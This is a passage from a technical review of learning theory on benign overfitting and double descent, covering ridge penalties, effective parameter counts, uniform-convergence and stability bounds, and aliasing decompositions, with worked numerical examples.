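| Gaussian, η = 3 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 0% |

Every nonlinear kernel stores all the facts when the penalty goes to zero. The linear model has too few parameters to store them all and loses about 20% even without a penalty. Finite-width networks approach the kernel results as they widen, and they need enough width to store every fact. The last row shows the opposite problem, where the built-in penalty is too large and adding a positive penalty can't correct it.

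The differences in rule error are small, so an exact fit raises the error only modestly here, even with a poorly chosen kernel. With the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, tuning lowers the ReLU kernel's error to 20.3%, close to the lowest possible error of 20.1%. With this loss, no kernel reaches its best rule error while fitting all the training data exactly.

Kernels also learn the rule slowly. With squared loss, Farné and colleagues show that the rule error falls in proportion to 1/√(n/d) for every kernel and every penalty, while the lowest possible error falls in proportion to d/n. With 10% facts and 100 examples per dimension, the formulas give a rule error of about 3% for kernels and a lowest possible error of about 0.7%. They ask whether any network can reach the faster rate and still store the facts. In *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature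 Decoder-Only Transformers*, Saravanan describes a transformer in which one part of the representation represents the rule and an independent part remains for the facts.

Farné and colleagues also built a version of the task from CIFAR-10. Cats and dogs followed the rule, and 1,228 of the 6,144 training images were cars with random labels, which served as the facts. They trained two convolutional networks without a penalty, froze all but the last layer, and refitted that layer with different ridge penalties. At the penalty that gave the best test accuracy, a model with untrained random features failed to memorize many of the facts, the trained two-layer network missed fewer of them, and the trained four-layer network memorized them all. But the cars look different from the cats and dogs in the test set, so a network can store their labels without affecting its predictions for the other classes.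 The theoretical model is a harder test because its facts and rule-following examples come from the same distribution.

Modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, is a less favorable case for a perfect fit. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* trains two-layer networks on it with many wrong labels. The networks form an internal structure that captures the rule, but fitting the wrong labels suppresses the rule in their output.

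### Choosing in practice

A ridge penalty is the better choice when label noise is large compared with the signal the model has not yet learned, when the signal is spread evenly over the directions of the data or lies in the low-variance ones, or when the model has about as many parameters as training examples. An exact fit is as good or better when the labels are nearly clean, the signal lies in a few high-variance directions, and very many low-variance directions absorb the remaining errors. It also suits cases where the model must recall individual training examples or where rare cases make up much of the test data.

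Nobody knows the true coefficients or the noise level in advance, but cross-validation can compare the options, including the exact fit. For ridge regression, the prediction error on example i after training on all the others is

[(XXᵀ + δI)⁻¹y]ᵢ / [(XXᵀ + δI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

where the denominator is the i-th diagonal entry. Hastie and colleagues point out that this expression still works at δ = 0, where every training error is zero, so one can estimate the test error of a perfect fit without retraining. They also prove that, with equally scaled features, choosing a positive penalty this way gives the same risk in the limit as knowing the best one. For data with many weak directions, the search should include zero and small negative values.

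## How to measure complexity, and whether the U-shaped curve is really broken

A ridge penalty makes a model simpler without removing any parameters, so the number of parameters cannot be the only measure of complexity. Whether test error still follows a U-shaped curve depends on which measure is plotted on the horizontal axis. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) follows the common view that double descent is "a striking departure" from the classical picture. Others argue that the departure disappears with a better measure.

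### Length and effective parameters

In learning theory, the capacity of a set of classifiers is roughly the largest number of examples that they can label in every possible way. Gerbelot and colleagues note that this number is d for linear classifiers on d features. If the weight vector's length is at most B and the inputs are normalized, the capacity is about B², however many features there are. Counting parameters can also understate capacity, since networks with a sine activation function have infinite capacity even with one hidden unit.

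Another measure comes from the way many methods form predictions. Nearest neighbors, linear regression and decision trees all predict with a weighted sum of the training labels:

f̂(x) = s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ

If the weights do not depend on the labels, label noise gives this prediction a variance of σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Statisticians define the effective number of parameters as n times the average of that sum over the training inputs. It equals p for least squares and n/k for k-nearest neighbors. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, average over new inputs instead, because double descent appears only in the error on new inputs.

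In the earlier example with 100 Gaussian training examples, σ² = 1 and r² = 5, the variance formulas give this count directly:

| Features | Squared length of β̂ | Effective parameters, training inputs | Effective parameters, new inputs | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 5.37 | 27 | 38 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 6.02 | 50 | 102 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 15.00 | 90 | 1,000 | 10.00 |
| 110 | 15.66 | 100 | 1,111 | 11.57 |
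| 150 | 5.37 | 100 | 204 | 3.71 |
| 200 | 3.51 | 100 | 101 | 3.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 100 | 11 | 4.61 |

The models in the last four rows fit the training data exactly. When they are ordered by length or by effective parameters at new inputs, their risk falls and then rises, as in the textbook U-shaped curve. But the models below the threshold lie on a different curve. The models with 27 and 150 features have the same squared length, but their risks differ tenfold. Those with 50 and 200 features have nearly the same number of effective parameters, but their risks are 1.02 and 3.51. Neither measure captures the bias, which is zero for the smaller model in each pair and large for the other.

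### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth and colleagues repeated the experiments on trees, boosting and linear regression in which Belkin and colleagues had found double descent, mostly with 10,000 MNIST digits. In the tree experiment, the horizontal axis first counts leaves and then counts trees. When Curth and colleagues varied the two separately, neither curve had a second descent. Test error was U-shaped or L-shaped as they added leaves with the number of trees fixed, and it fell and leveled off as they averaged more trees with the number of leaves fixed. They could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

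Boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, gave the same result. The original experiment added trees until training error was near zero, then averaged several independently boosted models.

Curth and colleagues show that minimum-norm linear regression has two ways to add parameters, although it seems to have only one. Its weights lie in the span of the n training inputs, so we can compute them by first finding n perpendicular directions that span the inputs, without using the labels, and then running ordinary least squares on the inputs' coordinates along those directions. In the earlier toy case with input (1, 2) and label 5, the only direction is (1, 2)/√5. The input's coordinate along it is √5, so the coefficient must also be √5 to produce the label 5, which gives the weights (1, 2) again.

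Past p = n, the model still fits only n coefficients, and adding features only changes the directions they apply to. To separate the effect of the number of coefficients from that of the number of features, they fitted coefficients only along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Test error was U-shaped in the number of directions kept, and it fell as they added features while keeping that number fixed. Switching more than once between adding directions and adding features produced several peaks in test error. Test error could also descend a second time in models that never fit their training data exactly, so a second descent does not require interpolation.

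Plotting test error against effective parameters at new inputs moved the points from the second descent in all three experiments back onto U-shaped curves. Each number of trees, or of extra features, has its own U, and larger numbers give lower, flatter curves.

This result restores the U-shaped curve but not the old advice about model size, because adding random features and taking the minimum-norm fit still produces a peak at p = n. For linear regression, the new count equals the noise variance multiplied by n/σ², so if the effective count falls during a second descent, the noise variance falls too. The smallest singular value already explained why that happens. The count's practical advantage is that it requires new inputs but not their labels, so it could help choose among models that all have zero training error. Curth and colleagues tried this with boosted trees and call the evidence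 anecdotal.

### Effective parameters in neural networks

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, approximate a neural network's prediction by a weighted sum of the training labels. They write the trained network's output as its starting output plus the change made by every training step, and replace each change with its linear approximation at that step. With squared loss, each approximated change is linear in the labels, so the total is a weighted sum of the labels plus a term from the starting weights.

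They checked the approximation on a three-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. The approximation's error was negligible with small learning rates, and it was orders of magnitude smaller than the error of a single linear approximation around the starting weights.

They then trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As the networks widened, test error showed double descent. The effective count at the training inputs kept rising, while the count at new inputs fell once the networks' width passed the threshold. They also found that in grokking, where test error falls long after a network has fitted its training data, the two counts diverged at about the time the test error fell.

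This is evidence that the linear account also applies to small networks, but it covers only squared loss, a single output and learning rates small enough for the approximation to hold. The method also requires the network's gradients at every training and test example at every step, which Jeffares and colleagues say is probably too much computation for very large models. Because a network's gradients change during training in ways that depend on the labels, its effective count only approximates its noise variance.

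### A preference for simple solutions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and argues that neither benign overfitting nor double descent requires new theory or is specific to neural networks. The recipe Wilson proposes is a very flexible model with a "soft" preference for simple solutions, which favors some solutions without excluding any. The main example is a polynomial of high degree with the penalty

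γ̃w₁² + γ̃²w₂² + γ̃³w₃² + …, with γ̃ above 1

which makes higher powers more expensive. If the data lie on a line, the model uses a line, although it could fit anything. A polynomial of degree 150 with this kind of penalty fitted both simple and complicated curves sensibly, and it could also fit pure noise. In a comparison on three problems of varying difficulty, a penalized polynomial of degree 15 did as well as or better than plain polynomials of degree 2 and 15 at every sample size.

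The theory Wilson has in mind is decades old. Before seeing the data, assign each possible model h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − q, every model satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/q))/(2n)]

The bound depends on the weight of the model that training returns, not on the number of models. If shorter descriptions get larger weights, a model that compresses to C bits has ln(1/P(h)) of at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a probability distribution over models. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that guarantees at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. By the formula above, with q = 0.05, a network that makes no training errors would have to compress to about 4,000 bits to get that guarantee.

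These bounds are small for real labels and large for random ones, as Zhang and colleagues had required of any explanation. They do not show that fitting wrong labels is harmless. With 5% of the labels flipped at random, encoding the flips alone takes about 0.29n bits, so the formula would guarantee no better than 32% error, compared with 18% for the earlier counting bound on exact fits. Part of the disagreement is over what "benign" means. Wilson calls overfitting benign if the model can fit noise and still predicts well on structured data, whereas Bartlett and colleagues require the excess risk to vanish when the labels are noisy.

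Wilson explains the second descent by effective dimensionality, a measure that David MacKay introduced and Maddox and colleagues applied to deep networks:

λ₁/(λ₁ + α) + λ₂/(λ₂ + α) + …

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and α is a constant. The sum counts the directions in weight space that the data determine. Wilson reports that the sum falls as models grow past the threshold, both for a ResNet and for a linear model, because larger models have more room for solutions that the data constrain only loosely in most directions.

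Curth and colleagues object that in linear regression the count does not fall once p exceeds n. The nonzero eigenvalues are those of XXᵀ, and adding a feature adds a matrix to XXᵀ that can raise its eigenvalues but never lower them. The count therefore cannot fall unless the features or α are rescaled as the model grows. With α = 1, the count in the Gaussian example rises from about 94 at 110 features to 99.9 at 1,000. The measure may still be informative for neural networks, but it does not give a single explanation for them and for linear regression.

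Wilson also argues that the training algorithm matters less than many assume. Chiang and colleagues drew network weights at random until they fit the data, and the resulting networks predicted about as well as trained ones. If so, most exact fits of a large network must predict well. That is not true of minimum-norm regression, where prediction quality depends heavily on which exact fit is chosen. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* takes the opposite view from Wilson on classical theory, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) calls finding the complexity measure that training minimizes in each setting "a challenging puzzle". Wilson agrees that researchers are only beginning to understand why larger networks tend toward simpler solutions.

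### Guarantees for every model at once

Uniform-convergence bounds are the classical bounds that cover every model in a class at once. After the random-label experiments, many researchers tried to make these bounds work by restricting the class to networks with small weights. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested how the resulting bounds depend on the amount of data.

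They trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on MNIST subsets of increasing size n. Test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43). The distance the weights moved from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the bounds, which contain such distances, grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At those rates, ten times as much data divides the test error by 2.7 and multiplies the bounds by almost 5. The bounds behaved better with larger training batches.

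They also proved that in some settings no choice of class gives a useful uniform convergence bound. Even if the class contains only the models that gradient descent returns, all with test error below a small ε, the best such bound on their test error is about 1 − ε.

The simple classifier that sums yᵢxᵢ over the training examples shows how this can happen. In the earlier example with 10 million dimensions, but with all 1,000 labels correct, the signal on a new input is about ten times the noise, so the classifier is almost never wrong. Suppose we reverse the noise in every training input and keep the signal. If the noise is symmetric, this mirrored sample is as likely as the original. On each mirrored example, the memorized noise contributes 10,000,000 toward the wrong label and the signal only 1,000,000 toward the correct one, so the classifier gets all of them wrong. By symmetry, the classifier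 trained on the mirrored sample gets every original example wrong, although it is almost never wrong on new inputs. The class therefore contains a classifier whose training error and test error differ by almost 100 percentage points.

Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly useless in their settings, which directly answers Wilson. They add that the numerically small bounds known at the time applied to compressed or otherwise modified networks. But their proof concerns constructed examples and leaves open whether the approach works when training includes a penalty such as weight decay. The proof also doesn't contradict the classical theory. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence is necessary for a problem to be learnable in the general sense, yet can fail to explain why a particular algorithm generalizes on a particular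 distribution.

### Bounds for short exact fits

The classifier trained on the mirrored sample spoils the guarantee although it does not fit the original training data. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, leave such models out. They consider only vectors that fit the training data exactly and have length at most B, and they prove a bound for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Leaving out correction terms, every such vector has

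test risk ≤ B²τ/n

where τ is the sum of the eigenvalues that remain after setting aside a few strong directions.

The earlier example, with ten strong directions and a million weak ones, has n = 1,000 and τ = 10. The minimum-norm fit has a squared length of about 105, so the bound is 1.05. The actual test risk is about 1.011, of which 1 is unavoidable noise. An exact fit that is 10% longer has a bound of 1.27. Length is therefore informative here when comparing only exact fits to the same data.

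The bound has to be this tight to be useful. With an extra factor of 2 it would give 2.1, and we could not tell a harmless fit from one that doubles the error. Earlier norm-based bounds had larger constants and logarithmic factors, which made them too loose to prove benign overfitting. With their bound, Koehler and colleagues recover the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues in slightly more general form, and they extend the method to other norms, including ℓ1.

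The correction terms matter at realistic values of n. The constant in the proof can be as large as 66, and at that value the theorem gives no guarantee for ten strong directions until n exceeds about 43,000. The result also covers only Gaussian inputs and linear models, although Koehler and colleagues see no reason why it should be limited to them.

### Stability arguments

A different classical argument does not need a class of models. If replacing one training example barely changes a method's predictions, the method cannot depend much on the accidents of its sample, so its training error must be close to its test error. Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, applies this to the whole course of training. Suppose two runs differ in one example, and let Δₜ be the distance between their predictions after step t. If each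 step satisfies

Δₜ₊₁ ≤ aₜΔₜ + bₜ

then unrolling the recursion bounds the final distance, and with it the gap between training and test error. For example, if every aₜ is 0.9 and every bₜ is 0.01, the distance never exceeds 0.1.

Katende also states that this explanation must fail for some harmless exact fits, and gives a proof sketch based on the linear regression of Bartlett and colleagues. An exact fit reproduces a noisy label at its own input. Removing that example returns the prediction there to roughly the true value, a change of about σ. Stability in this sense is measured at the worst input, so it includes this change even when the fit is harmless. In the example with a million weak directions, one label's noise changes the prediction at a typical new input by only about 0.003σ. An argument that averages over inputs could therefore work even though the worst-case version fails.

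### Aliasing instead of bias and variance

Transtrum, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition*, replace the bias-variance split altogether. They assume that some complete, possibly infinite, list of features describes the labels exactly, noise included. The model uses some of these features and leaves out the rest. For a single training set, the error then has three parts:

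- **Model insufficiency** is the contribution of the features left out. It can only shrink as the model grows.
- **Data insufficiency** is the part of the modeled coefficients that the training inputs do not determine. It is zero while the data determine every coefficient, and it can only grow as features are added.
- **Aliasing** is the error that arises when the fit attributes the effect of left-out features to the modeled ones.

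The term "aliasing" comes from signal processing, where a fast wave sampled too rarely looks like a slow one. Suppose the single training input is (0.1, 1) and the true weights are (1, 1), so the label is 1.1. A model that uses only the first feature needs a weight of 11 to fit this label. Its aliasing error is 10 and its model insufficiency is 1, so with independent inputs of variance 1 its risk is 10² + 1² = 101. With both features, the minimum-norm fit is about (0.11, 1.09). No feature is missing, so the data insufficiency of 0.80 is the whole risk.

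Transtrum and colleagues prove that adding a feature cannot reduce the maximum factor by which the fit magnifies left-out effects if the feature's values on the training inputs are not a linear combination of those of earlier features. This is because the smallest nonzero singular value of the feature matrix cannot rise. If the values are such a combination, that singular value cannot fall and the maximum magnification cannot rise. For generic features, the switch between the two cases comes at p = n, which gives the usual single peak. With structured features, it can come earlier or happen several times. In their materials science example, a model that predicts the formation energy of alloys has several peaks below p = n and nothing notable at p = n.

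The discrete Fourier transform fits the data exactly at p = n and works well on noisy signals. When the samples are evenly spaced, its features are perpendicular and equally long on the training inputs, so all singular values are equal and the fit does not magnify noise. The peak at the threshold therefore comes from irregular features, not from p = n itself.

For Gaussian inputs, averaging the three parts gives the three terms in Hastie and colleagues' formula for models that leave out features. The new decomposition therefore agrees with the old results, but it moves the non-monotonic part of the curve into a single term. Much of that term depends only on the inputs, so one can estimate where peaks will fall before collecting any labels.

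Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, note that the aliasing approach locates the peaks accurately but does not predict the curve's exact shape. They reconstructed sea-surface temperatures at 44,219 locations from a few sensors, using 100 basic patterns. Error peaked sharply when there were about as many sensors as patterns, as long as the measurements contained noise or variation outside those patterns. A penalty based on the known variance of each pattern removed the peak in every configuration they tested.

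### Predicting well while fitting badly

All these accounts treat an exact fit as the endpoint for training error. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, describe a linear problem without label noise in which the best available predictor has higher training error than a model that always outputs zero.

Each of n training inputs has the same strong coordinate √V and its own set of d weak coordinates, perpendicular to everyone else's and with squared length d. Every label is 1. On new inputs, the label is the strong coordinate divided by √V. Consider the predictors that add up the training inputs and multiply the sum by a number a. Their errors are

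training error = [a(nV + d) − 1]²

test error = (anV − 1)² + a²nd

The exact fit sets a = 1/(nV + d), while test error is lowest at a = V/(nV² + d). With V = 100, d = 50,000 and n = 15 examples, the exact fit has a test error of 0.94, barely below the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The best a gives a test error of 0.25, but it predicts about 26 at every training input, where the label is 1. The exact fit needs 500 examples to reach a test error of about 0.25.

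Weak coordinates dominate the training inputs, so an exact fit gives too little weight to the strong coordinate. A predictor that corrects this overshoots on the training inputs, because they contain exactly the weak directions it has added up. Ranade and Sahai show that a single pass of stochastic gradient descent with a large step size finds such predictors, and that the training error can rise during the pass.

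This is a problem for using vector length to measure complexity. The better predictor points in the same direction as the minimum-norm fit but is 26 times as long, so choosing the shorter vector gives the worse predictor. The negative ridge penalties of Kobak and colleagues corrected a milder version of the same excessive shrinkage. The conclusion holds for predictors that are linear in the input, but a nonlinear combination of the same training examples can predict well without a large training error.
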